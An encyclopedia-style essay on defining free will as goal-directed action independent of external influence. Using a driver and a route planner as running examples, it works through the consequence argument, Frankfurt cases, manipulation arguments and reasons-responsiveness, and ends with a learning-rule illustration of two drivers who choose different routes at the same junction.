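# Free will as goal-directed action independent of external influence, in humans and machines

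## What the definition claims, and five meanings of "independent"

Free will is a kind of control that an agent has over its own choices and actions. Philosophers usually say that a free action is "up to" the agent, either because the agent could have done something else or because the action started in the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) traces the dispute over these two conditions from Plato and Aristotle to the present, and ties its importance to blame and praise, which people seem to deserve only for what was up to them. Nearly all of that dispute concerns humans, but a much smaller literature is about whether a machine could have free will.

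One family of definitions in both literatures requires that an agent act toward its own goals and that its surroundings not settle what it does. The lawyer Alžběta Krausová and the computer scientist Hananel Hazan gave an unusually explicit version in *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of *Beyond AI* (edited by Romportl, Ircing and colleagues, 2013). They ask whether a machine with the full range of human mental abilities would need free will, which they define as an "independent force" that determines its own purpose, creates intentions and changes them deliberately and unpredictably, forms goals to match, picks strategies on the advice of an "intelligence unit", and orders actions. They say such a will is "free to ignore external stimuli or past experience".

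Their example is a driver who can change her route at any time, according to feelings and desires that may not be logical, and who can leave the road that everyone else takes. A mechanical counterpart is a driverless car whose route planner picks the roads to an address and picks again when one of them closes. The philosopher Christian List mentions smart route planners in *Can AI systems have free will* (2025) as an example of "weak" AI, meaning artificial intelligence narrower than the human kind. The driver and the planner can make the same turn at the same junction, and it is hard to say what, if anything, the driver does there that the planner does not.

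### Goal direction and independence

Goal-directed action is behaviour that an agent chooses because it represents an outcome, aims at it, and adjusts its means when circumstances change. The route planner does this in a modest way. Independence is a separate condition, and some authors require only one of the two. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, proposed a "simple deterministic free will" in which a system computes its possible actions and their consequences and then decides which it prefers. A driver who met only this condition would always take the best road home. Krausová and Hazan describe the proposal and find it too simple to match human mental life. Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, takes the opposite approach and says an agent has free will if, after a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. Meeting that condition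 alone would give a driver no particular reason to get home.

Krausová and Hazan take part of their idea of independence from the psychologist Chris Frith, whom they quote (as "Firth") for the criterion that behaviour originates "in the behaving individual rather than in the environment". In *The psychology of volition* (2013), Frith uses this criterion for a fairly narrow purpose, to distinguish voluntary acts from reflexes by outside observation, regardless of what the agent feels. Many animals meet it, including invertebrates. The criterion allows past experience a large role and doesn't require that an agent be able to ignore it. A pigeon that pecks a disc for food acts on values it learned from earlier experience of its surroundings, but the peck still counts as self-generated because no particular stimulus triggers it at that moment. Krausová and Hazan say they mean something broader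 than Frith does, but that added breadth is the contentious part of their definition.

A weaker version comes from engineering. In *How to avoid ethically relevant Machine Consciousness*, an essay that was not peer reviewed, Lodwich (2016) uses "free will" to mean that autonomous systems contain internal processes and policies that are difficult to influence from outside. He describes the policies as layered, with a core of unconditional ones that "in humans we sometimes call values". On this account, freedom is a matter of degree because the difficulty of influencing a system is too. Lodwich considers this kind of freedom compatible with a deterministic mind.

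Pursuing a goal and being independent of external influence are in tension. External influence is anything outside the agent that affects what it does, including a push, a threat, an upbringing, an instruction that a user types into a chatbot, or the training that shaped a program. If the driver ignored all of it, she would miss the red light, the closed bridge and the street sign, and she would not get home. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019) use nearly the same example in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*. Their driver, Mary, pulls away when the light turns green. An outside cue times her movement, yet she acts voluntarily, to get home, and they argue that most voluntary goal-directed behaviour is like this. They complain that neuroscience has mostly defined voluntary action by the absence of an outside trigger and has not adequately described the pursuit of goals.

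For agents of a certain kind the tension has a proof. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat an agent as a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and puts out an action. Goals can be chains of sub-goals, up to some length *n*, and the agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. The theorem states that, for *n* greater than 1, anyone who has the agent's rule can work out an estimate *P̂* from it, with an error no larger than

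$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which branch it starts on, since a competent agent starts on the one more likely to succeed. If a road is clear half the time, we can estimate that probability to within 0.1 from the choices of a flawless agent that can handle chains of 51 sub-goals. We get the same precision from an agent that is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible one, if it can handle chains of 101. So even a rather clumsy agent has a good model of its surroundings if it can handle long enough goals.

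Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action, which need no such model. They assume a finite world that the agent observes completely and whose rules stay the same. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that behave partly at random.

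This rules out one reading of Krausová and Hazan's definition, on which a will reaches distant goals without being influenced by its surroundings at all. But it does not show that the surroundings determine each choice. A driver who knows every road in the county can still choose between two equally good ones. "Free to ignore" therefore has to mean that the agent can ignore some influences while relying on others. Which ones it must be able to ignore depends on what "independent" means. The word has at least five meanings, and an agent can be independent in one sense but not in another.

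### Uncaused

A choice is *uncaused* when no prior cause fixes it. If the driver's left turn is uncaused, she could have turned right even with everything up to that moment exactly as it was. Krausová and Hazan quote a dictionary definition that uses this sense, in which free choices are "not determined by prior causes or by divine intervention". The opposing view is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens next.

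The main positions on free will differ over whether determinism matters. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Their best-known argument is that our acts would then follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts would not be up to us either. Incompatibilists who believe that we are free are called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to the political movement). One of them, Robert Kane, defines free will as the power to be the "ultimate creator and sustainer" of some of one's own purposes (quoted on the website Information Philosopher). Krausová and Hazan's force that "determines its own purpose" sounds much like this, though they take no position on whether free will exists.

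Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) begins the modern history of this view with Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants to do. On that view, only the wrong kind of cause takes away freedom. Free-will sceptics think that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise. Many argue from determinism, but an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* also records a few philosophers who think free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true.

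Physics and conceptual argument bear on this meaning, but experiments on people test it only indirectly. In one experiment that Frith reviews, digits that participants did not consciously see shifted their free choices by about 5 per cent, which he considers too little to prove that a person's history completely determines what the person does. Nobody can return the driver to the junction with the same past to see whether the choice would be the same. An engineer can restore the planner's saved state and run it again, and an ordinary program will make the same turn. If the planner used a quantum random-number generator, which Krausová and Hazan recommend for future machines because they want unpredictability, its pick between two equal roads may no longer have a cause that fixes it. It is hard to see why that would make the pick any more the planner's own. List drops the requirement, arguing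 that neither science nor everyday talk about responsibility needs a choice "unconstrained by the laws of nature".

### Unprompted

A choice is *unprompted* when no outside trigger starts it. For example, the driver leaves her usual road for the coast without a sign, closure or passenger prompting her. This is Frith's criterion, and it allows any number of causes inside her. The planner fails it because it starts when someone enters an address and replans when the traffic data change. But this failure is superficial, since a timer that started the car every Friday would remove the outside trigger, and few people would think it brought the car closer to free will.

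Bonicalzi and Haggard propose a more useful measure of autonomy, which is how much of the information guiding an action the agent generates. When Mary's traffic light breaks down, she has to decide for herself when it is safe to go by watching the pedestrians and other cars and drawing on her experience as a driver. Her goal is the same as before, but she has to generate more of the information she acts on. On their account, she is more autonomous at the broken light than at the working one, even though she responds to the street at both.

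Laboratory experiments suit this question because an experimenter can give or withhold a cue. *Voluntary action as problem-solving* reports a study in which 26 people in a brain scanner solved a puzzle that took several moves. In some trials they generated the solution themselves, and in others a stimulus drove the moves. They took longer over the first move than over later ones only in the self-generated trials, which fits the idea that they were planning ahead. Such results show that the brain handles the two cases differently, but not that people feel free in one and unfree in the other. In *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice*, the feeling of choosing freely did not match the experimenters' definition of a free action.

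### Uncoerced

A choice is *uncoerced* when no force or threat compels it. If a man in the back seat points a gun at the driver and tells her to take the coast road, she still steers, reads the signs and pursues a goal, which is now to stay alive. So a coerced action can still be fully goal-directed. Bonicalzi and Haggard retell a similar case from Aristotle, in which sailors throw their cargo overboard to save their lives in a storm. Aristotle classed such acts as mixed, because the sailors act willingly but the storm leaves them no clear alternative.

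The owner can use force on the planner by locking the steering. Threatening it is harder, because a threat works through something the victim wants to keep, and a planner whose only goal is to reach the address has very little to lose.

Thought experiments test where pressure becomes compulsion, and courts have to decide this in real cases. We can learn little about uncaused choice from court decisions. As List points out, a judge who holds someone responsible does not require that the person could break the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed their character.

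### Unmanipulated

A choice is *unmanipulated* when no other agent implanted the goal by bypassing the chooser's judgement. Suppose a neuroscientist has used a hidden implant to give the driver a strong wish to see the sea. She weighs the coast road against the motorway as she normally would, notices no pressure, and goes. No one has threatened her, and no sign triggered her choice, but most people hesitate to call the choice hers. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Alfred Mele addresses this by adding a condition about the act's history. An act is free only if its explanation includes no outside manipulation that bypassed the person's critical faculties. Two drivers who are alike in every present respect could then differ in freedom because of how each acquired her wish.

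This condition seems odd when applied to the route planner. Someone else supplied its destination, but the planner never had any judgement about where to go that could be bypassed. We could say that it passes trivially or that the test does not apply to it, and the choice matters a good deal for machines that learn their goals in training.

Most of the evidence for this meaning comes from thought experiments, because nobody has built the implant. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) groups manipulation with coercion by defining free will as an agent's own selection among alternatives "without interference from other agents". This definition allows the selection to be deterministic, so it rules out interference by people and machines but not causes in general.

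### Resistant

A goal is *resistant* when an agent keeps it even though circumstances push against it. The driver means to go home by way of the sea, and she sticks to that plan through rain, a traffic jam and an hour of complaints from her passengers. Lodwich uses "independent" in this sense. This meaning removes much of the tension between goal direction and independence, because an agent can keep its goal and still respond to its surroundings when choosing how to reach it. If the coast road closes, for example, the driver looks for another way to the sea.

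The planner is very good at this. It keeps the same address and changes the route as often as the roads require, but it had no part in choosing that address. The driver with the implant could be just as steadfast. We should therefore doubt that resistance is a complete account of free will, because it shows how firmly an agent holds a goal but not where the goal came from.

It is, however, the easiest of the five to measure. An experimenter applies pressure and counts how often behaviour changes. The subjects can be people in awkward social situations or AI agents, which are programs that plan and take several steps toward a goal using tools such as a browser. Today these programs are usually built on a large language model. Researchers can also use formal models to express the same idea as a number. Surveys show which of these conditions people have in mind when they call an act free. If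 most respondents required uncaused choice, we would learn what they mean by "free", but not whether the driver has uncaused choice.

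## Thought experiments about coercion, manipulation and alternatives

Hobbes held that freedom is finding "no stop" in doing what one wants. By this definition, a driver is free when the road is open, the car works and nobody is holding her arms. David Hume defined freedom as "a power of acting or of not acting ...", a line quoted in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Philosophers call this position classical compatibilism. It explains why a locked door takes away freedom while a strong wish to stay in the room does not. Determinism doesn't threaten this kind of freedom, because people whose desires have causes can still act on them without obstruction.

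Classical compatibilists also had to explain in what sense the driver could have turned right when she turned left. They usually answered that she could have turned right in the sense that she would have done so if she had chosen to. That can be true even when the past and the laws of nature fixed the left turn. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, gives a counterexample of the kind that critics used against this conditional analysis in the 1960s. Someone has a phobia that prevents him from choosing to touch a red sweet. If he did choose to touch it, he would, because his arm works normally. The analysis therefore wrongly counts him as able to touch it.

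Like the phobia, an addiction is an impediment inside the person. An addict who takes the drug does what he wants, and nothing external stops him. Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what he lacks by distinguishing ordinary desires from desires about desires. The addict typically wants the drug but does not want that craving to move him. On Frankfurt's account, a person acts freely when he acts on a desire that he wants to be moved by, which the reluctant addict does not. But someone could also tamper with a person's desires about his desires. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical wireless device that makes a man want to be moved by a particular desire and then leaves him to deliberate as usual. He meets Frankfurt's condition, even though his wish to be moved by that desire came from whoever held the device.

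McKenna quotes a cruder case that Richard Taylor published in 1963. A physiologist has wired a man to an instrument with buttons. One button makes the man will to raise his hand, another to kick, and a third to squeeze the trigger of a rifle that the physiologist has aimed at a passer-by. Nothing impedes these movements, so the man is free by Hume's standard, but Taylor thought he was obviously a puppet. Classical compatibilists allow that a volition has causes, and Taylor saw no way for them to object when the cause is a physiologist pressing buttons.

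### The consequence argument

Taylor's case leaves unclear whether the threat to free will comes from the causes themselves or from the man at the buttons. *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) describes a case with the causes but no manipulator. A judge has only to raise his right hand at a certain time to save a criminal from execution. He doesn't, and the criminal dies. The judge is not tied up or paralysed, nobody has pressured, drugged or hypnotised him, and he has thought the matter over calmly. These stipulations rule out coercion and manipulation, so only determinism could have taken away his ability to raise his hand.

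Van Inwagen makes determinism precise by putting it in terms of descriptions: a complete description of the world at any instant, together with the laws of physics, entails the complete description at any other instant. Let $P_0$ describe the world at some moment before the judge's birth, let $P$ describe it at *T*, and let $L$ be all the laws of physics joined into one statement. In slightly simplified wording, the argument runs:

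1. If determinism is true, $P_0$ and $L$ together entail $P$.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at *T*, $P$ would be false.
3. If premise 2 holds and the judge could have raised his hand, he could have made $P$ false.
4. If he could have made $P$ false, and $P_0$ and $L$ together entail $P$, then he could have made the conjunction of $P_0$ and $L$ false.
5. If he could have made that conjunction false, he could have made $L$ false.
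6. He could not have made $L$ false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand at *T*.

Premises 1 to 3 follow more or less from the definitions. Premise 4 rests on the logical point that if one statement entails another, whatever would make the second false would also make the first false. Premise 5 relies on the past being fixed. Van Inwagen illustrates this with the joint claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He could make this claim false only by going to Alaska, because he cannot change what happened to the Armada.

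Van Inwagen defends premise 6 with a story about a physicist. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but the physicist could build an accelerator that would push protons past that speed and decides not to because it would cost too much. Then the statement that nothing travels faster than light is true, but it is not a law. If anyone can make a statement false, even by raising a hand, it is not a law of physics.

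A classical compatibilist might rewrite each "could have" as "would have, if he had chosen to". Van Inwagen replies that premise 6 still looks true when rewritten, since anyone who chose to falsify a law would fail. If a rewritten premise turned out false, he would conclude that the rewriting had changed its meaning, because he has argued for each original premise separately.

Later compatibilists have mostly rejected premise 6. David Lewis gave the best-known reason in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), which distinguishes two senses of being able to make a law false. In the strong sense, the judge's act would itself break a law or cause a law-breaking event. Lewis agreed that nobody can do that. In the weak sense, the judge could have done something such that, had he done it, some law would have been broken. Lewis thought the judge did have this ability. Had the judge raised his hand,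 a tiny law-breaking event would have occurred just beforehand, and the hand would then have gone up without breaking any law. Premise 6 is therefore false on the weak reading. On the strong reading it is true, but premise 5 fails, because raising the hand would falsify the conjunction of $P_0$ and $L$ without itself falsifying $L$.

Van Inwagen later answered that this amounts to an ability to work miracles. If the prophet Elijah is in Jerusalem now, his being in Babylon in ten minutes would not by itself break any law, but it would clearly be a miracle, since the past and the laws together rule it out. The judge's raising his hand would be a miracle for the same reason. However, van Inwagen's definition of a miracle is too broad. If Jesus rose from the dead against the laws of nature, every later event would count as a miracle, including the painting of Easter eggs. *Local-Miracle Compatibilism*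 (2021) criticizes Lewis but grants that his reply may work against some versions of the argument.

Lewis also left an outline of a more general account of ability, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle reconstruct in *Nihil Obstat*. On this account, a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, and an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. This is close to Hobbes's "stop", except that a phobia could presumably count as an obstacle. Van Inwagen admits that he has no alternative analysis of "can". His argument is valid, but its soundness depends on what "can" means, and neither side has defined it to the other's satisfaction.

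His position also requires less than some of his critics suppose. He points out that denying determinism doesn't commit anyone to uncaused events. The judge's reasons may cause his decision, as long as those reasons and everything else in the past leave another decision possible.

### The intervener who never intervenes

If the consequence argument works, the judge had no alternative. Whether he is therefore blameless depends on the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. People rely on this principle when they say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) observes. Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false.

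Frankfurt starts with coercion. A man called Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones may be so stubborn that he does what he has decided regardless of any threat, so the threat has no effect. Or he may panic, forget his decision and act out of fear alone, and then he isn't responsible for the act. But suppose Jones is a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat, and that he acts because of the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without the threat, because a threat excuses people only when it explains why they acted.

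Someone could object that the reasonable Jones might still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones will decide against it, he will intervene by whatever means necessary, such as a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's nerves. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. In McKenna's retelling, the act is shooting a man called Smith. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but it would be strange to excuse him for that reason, since everything happened as it would have without Black. Frankfurt says that readers who find Black distracting can replace him with a machine or with natural forces that have no purpose.

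Frankfurt argues that a circumstance can make an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about. We accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse because we assume that this is why the person acted. He would replace the principle with a narrower one, under which people are excused if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

These thought experiments concern moral responsibility, and what they show about free will depends on how it is defined. McKenna uses "free will" for the control that responsibility requires, so if Jones is responsible, he has free will. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares a decision to a fork in a road and defines free will as being able, at least sometimes, to take more than one branch. On that definition, a thought experiment could show at most that we can blame people who lack free will, not that free will is possible without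 alternatives.

The main objection to Frankfurt's case is a dilemma about how Black knows when to act. He needs some early sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier determines it, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide otherwise after giving it. By then it is too late for Black to prevent the decision, so Jones had an alternative.

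Frankfurt anticipated part of this. In a footnote he imagines that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. The twitch and the decision are causally connected, he says, but nothing earlier need have determined the twitch. This answers the charge that he assumes determinism throughout. But if nothing determined the twitch, it might not have happened, which leaves Jones with what *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes as a "flicker of freedom", the possibility of not producing the sign. The philosopher Carl Ginet holds that Jones is responsible only if the sign was preventable. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, objects that this condition begs the question, because a preventable sign is itself an alternative possibility, and the dispute is about whether Jones needs one.

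The complaint seems fair when the sign is a twitch. If Jones has no control over his face, the mere possibility that it could have stayed still can't explain why he deserves blame for a shooting. The flicker matters more if the sign is the first stage of the decision itself, such as a moment when Jones begins to lean toward firing. So the case gives real reason to doubt the principle, but it doesn't force anyone who already believes it to give it up. Some compatibilists agree with the objectors. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls Frankfurt's strategy for defending it a bad one, because his stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view.

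An incompatibilist can also fully agree with Frankfurt about Jones and still hold that determinism threatens responsibility, as *Responsibility and Control* (1982) explains. Black never intervenes, whereas the causes in a deterministic world produce the act. If those causes threaten responsibility, then responsibility depends on sourcehood, the condition that an action start in the agent and not in something beyond the agent's control. Philosophers have mostly argued about this condition by imagining manipulators who do intervene.

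### Professor Plum and the goddess Diana

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the free-will sceptic Derk Pereboom. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) sets out its recent form. Professor Plum decides to kill Ms. White, and does. Pereboom tells the story four times, changing only the origin of Plum's selfish reasoning. In each version, Plum meets every condition that leading compatibilists have proposed. His desires flow from his character without constraint, and he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He responds to reasons and can govern his behaviour by moral ones.

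In Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without their intervention he would not have been selfish enough to do it.

In Case 2, neuroscientists create Plum and program him to reason selfishly much of the time, but do not touch his brain afterwards. His selfish reasons determine his decision.

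In Case 3, Plum gets the same habits of thought from rigorous training at home and in his community rather than from neuroscientists, and the result is the same.

In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not free or responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could explain why Plum would become responsible, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He says the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision. An obvious objection is that ordinary people are not manipulated by a team of scientists. Pereboom responds by replacing the scientists with a machine that came into existence by chance and manipulates Plum in the same way. Plum seems no more responsible in this version,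 so the scientists' intentions can't be what excuses him.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument involves no brain tampering. *The Zygote Argument remixed* (Fischer, 2011) quotes the story in full. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the whole state of her deterministic universe and its laws, and she deduces that a zygote with a particular make-up, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man whose action will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote. The man, Ernie, grows up mentally healthy and self-controlled, has no relevant compulsions and deliberates well. Thirty years later, he judges that the action is best and performs it.

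The first premise of Mele's argument is that Ernie is not free or responsible for anything because of the way Diana produced his zygote. The second is that, as far as freedom is concerned, there is no significant difference between his zygote's origin and that of any normal zygote in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that determinism precludes free action. Mele doesn't accept this conclusion himself because he is undecided about the first premise.

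The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. In *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), Mickelson points out that Ernie and everyone like him might be unfree for some reason other than determinism. She suggests luck in what sort of person one is. Ernie did not create himself, and neither did anyone else, whether or not determinism is true. If that is why he lacks free will, then free will is impossible in an undetermined world too. After she raised this objection, Mele removed from his conclusion the claim that determinism is what takes freedom away.

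### The hard line and the soft line

A compatibilist can resist these arguments in two ways. The hard-line reply is to accept that the cases are alike and deny that the manipulated agent is unfree. The soft-line reply is to accept that he is unfree and point to a difference between him and the rest of us.

McKenna takes the hard line, although he admits that the opposing judgement is attractive. He works through Pereboom's cases in reverse. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters to responsibility, someone who starts by judging the ordinary Plum of Case 4 responsible can reach the same verdict about the Plum whose brain the scientists altered. As Fischer says, such a series shows at most that all its cases deserve the same verdict, and it doesn't establish which end to start from.

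Fischer takes the same approach to Ernie's case. John and Mary conceive a child when their contraception fails, and thirty years later their son performs some action in a deterministic world. The failure plainly has no bearing on whether he is responsible for it. Fischer then varies the story. John and Mary wanted a baby, or they had detailed hopes for him, or they conceived him at that exact moment because they believed he would then perform this very action. None of these changes seems to affect the son's responsibility. In another version, a robot in a fertility clinic implants the zygote because a random-number generator produces a 1. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has her own plans in mind, and he doesn't see how the swap matters. He describes the result as a stalemate in which each starting point weakens the other, not as a proof of compatibilism.

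The hard line is persuasive about Ernie. Nobody interferes with his thinking during his life, and a creator's plans look like a poor reason to excuse a healthy adult. Cova also argues, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support Mele's argument. The first premise has another weakness, which depends on why Ernie is supposed to be unfree. If the reason is that his actions have deterministic causes, the premise assumes what incompatibilists set out to prove. If the reason is that Diana manipulated him, ordinary people differ from him in that respect, because nobody designed them. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) examines four readings of the argument and finds that none of them threatens compatibilism.

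The hard line is much harder to accept in Case 1, where it implies that Plum may deserve blame for a murder he would not have committed if strangers had not altered his brain moments before. In *The Soft-line Solution*, Demetriou prefers the soft line partly because she thinks McKenna's reply fails to address many plausible readings of Pereboom's cases. Pereboom says in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that soft-liners have to show that the agent is responsible in some manipulation cases and not in others because those others lack some plausible compatibilist condition.

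Buckareff suggests that Plum's decision in Case 1 is not an ordinary intentional action. He draws on Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire caused the movement that satisfied it, but in the wrong way for him to have let go intentionally. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. The man's body does what he intends, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff argues that Case 1 has the same structure, because the causes of Plum's decision operate through the intentions of other people who can guarantee the outcome. If so, Plum does not decide to kill White in the ordinary sense, and we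 can conclude nothing about ordinary causes from his lack of responsibility.

This works well against a version of Case 1 in which the scientists steer each of Plum's thoughts, but in the recent version they only make him more selfish for a while. Pereboom compares this to the effect of stubbing a toe or hearing that one's team has lost, which nobody thinks robs us of agency. The comparison supports the claim that Plum is still an agent, but it also makes his innocence less obvious, because a stubbed toe does not normally excuse murder. The machine without a designer is a more serious difficulty for Buckareff. He extends his account to devices that carry out a designer's intentions by proxy, but this machine carries out nobody's intentions, and it is hard to believe that Plum would regain his agency just because no one built it.

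Pereboom can also drop Case 1 and start from Case 2, where the scientists programmed Plum long ago and now leave him alone. Soft-liners reply to cases with distant designers that Diana's effective intention makes Ernie's action the execution of her plan, whereas a normal agent's actions don't execute anyone else's plan. But the parents in Fischer's example conceive their son so that he will perform a particular action, and their plan doesn't seem to excuse him. *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* is another attempt to show that Mele's no-difference premise fails.

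A compatibilist can judge these cases differently. She can say that the man controlled through wires in Taylor's example is unfree, that Ernie is free, and that an influence stops defeating freedom somewhere between the two cases, but she then has to explain what makes the difference.

### Supplying reasons and bypassing them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a responsible agent must be responsive to reasons. They distinguish regulative control, which requires real alternatives, from guidance control, which depends only on how the action actually came about. They hold that responsibility requires only guidance control. To test for it, we keep fixed the kind of process that led to the choice, which they call the "mechanism", vary the reasons the agent faces, and consider what the agent would do.

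The test has a receptive part and a reactive part, and the receptive part is more demanding. To be receptive, a person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones. If the driver on the coast road thinks a ten-minute delay would be enough reason to turn back, she should think the same of an hour's delay, and she should see an injured cyclist on the verge as a reason to stop. To be reactive, she must be able to act on the reasons she recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation in which the same process gives her a sufficient reason to do otherwise and she does otherwise for that reason. An agent who meets both requirements is "moderately" reasons-responsive.

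This accounts for many of the verdicts so far. Frankfurt's Jones is responsible because Black plays no part in the process that actually leads to the shooting. We hold Jones's deliberation fixed, imagine him learning that a child is with Smith, and ask whether he would lower the gun. Taylor's wired man fails this test because he squeezes the trigger when the physiologist presses the button, whatever reasons there are not to. A road sign, a red light or a friend's advice can change what a driver does without making her less free, because each gives her a reason she can weigh.

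Threats are harder to classify. A passenger with a gun in the back seat also gives the driver a strong reason to obey. If she calmly concludes that she had better take the coast road, she is still responding to reasons, so she keeps guidance control. We can still excuse her because obeying was sensible. When a threat counts as duress in law is a separate matter. A driver who panics so badly that she can think only of the gun may have lost guidance control altogether, much like the Jones who forgot his own decision.

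Weak reactivity may also be too easy a requirement to meet. An addict who would put the drug away if a policeman walked in meets it, because he would react to one sufficient reason, but it's doubtful that he has enough control when there is no policeman.

Plum is the most awkward case, because Pereboom stipulates that he is moderately reasons-responsive in all four versions. The scientists' button changes how much weight Plum gives to his own interests, without giving him a new reason to kill White or stopping him from responding to reasons. He did not use his judgement to make that change, but his judgement works as usual afterwards, so he passes any test that looks only at the process leading to the decision. Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own, which depends on its history. Pereboom replies that Plum owns his mechanism in Case 1 as much as he does in Case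 2. Case 2 could still differ from Case 3, where Plum got his habits from other people's training and may have had some chance to judge what they were teaching him.

### What is left of the five meanings

These arguments give no support to unprompted choice as a meaning of "independent". A prompt usually works by giving the agent a reason, and nobody in the dispute thinks that Jones or Ernie would be freer if he had acted unprompted. The arguments do support resistance, but only in a modified form. The stubborn Jones, who does what he has decided regardless of the consequences, is as resistant as anyone could be, and Frankfurt denies that he is a reasonable man. A goal that no reason could change would fail even the weak test of reactivity. Freedom seems to require a goal that can withstand pressure but can still change in response to a good enough reason.

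Coercion still counts against freedom, but only when the threat explains the act, and most clearly when fear stops the person from weighing anything else. Freedom also still requires that a choice be unmanipulated, at least by interventions that take over the decision or prevent the agent from responding to reasons. This requirement is much less secure for manipulation that shaped the agent long ago. The hard-line view that such an agent can still be free has a reasonable case, and whether she is free may depend on how she acquired the values she now reasons with.

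Whether a free choice must be uncaused remains open. The consequence argument is valid, and anyone who rejects its sixth premise has to accept that the judge could have done something that would have required a break in the laws of nature. Frankfurt's case makes it less clear that responsibility requires alternatives. Mickelson's point about luck is especially awkward for libertarians, because even if nothing determined Ernie's choices, he would still not have made himself.

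## How past experience can ground a choice

Krausová and Hazan lean toward seeing a person's past as something a free will has to escape. They say a free will can set past experience aside, and they argue that someone who can act against what experience recommends, perhaps by following an emotion, will innovate and find better ways to survive. Riccardo Manzotti, whose *Machine Free Will* (2011) they summarise, takes nearly the opposite view, that a person's past can make a choice her own. He holds that a real choice is neither random nor the product of external causes alone. In his view, freedom comes in degrees, and an act is freer the more it results from causes formed by the agent's own history. A driver who brakes at a sudden horn is barely free, because she acts almost on instinct. She is much freer when she avoids a road because of what happened to her there last month.

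### Two drivers at one junction

Suppose the driver has two routes home, A and B, and keeps a value *V* for each, starting at 0. After each trip she gives it a score *r* and moves that route's value halfway toward the score:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.5\,(r - V)$$

Psychologists and engineers use rules of this kind to describe learning from reward. Her week goes like this:

| Day | Route | Score *r* | *V* before | *V* after |
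|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday | A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wednesday | B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Thursday | A, with a traffic jam | −6 | 3 | −1.5 |

On Friday, A has a value of −1.5 and B has a value of 1, so she takes B. Her neighbour learns by the same rule and had the same first three days, but he stayed at home on Thursday. For him A still has a value of 3, so he takes A. They reach the junction together and see the same traffic, so only their different histories can explain why they turn different ways. The order of events also matters. If the jam had come before the two good trips on A, the value of A would have ended at 2.25 and she would have stayed on A.

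This fits Manzotti's idea that an individual history can make a choice the agent's own. But that history also consists of external influences, since she had no more control over the jam than she has over a red light. Her own contribution is the way she turns such events into a preference.

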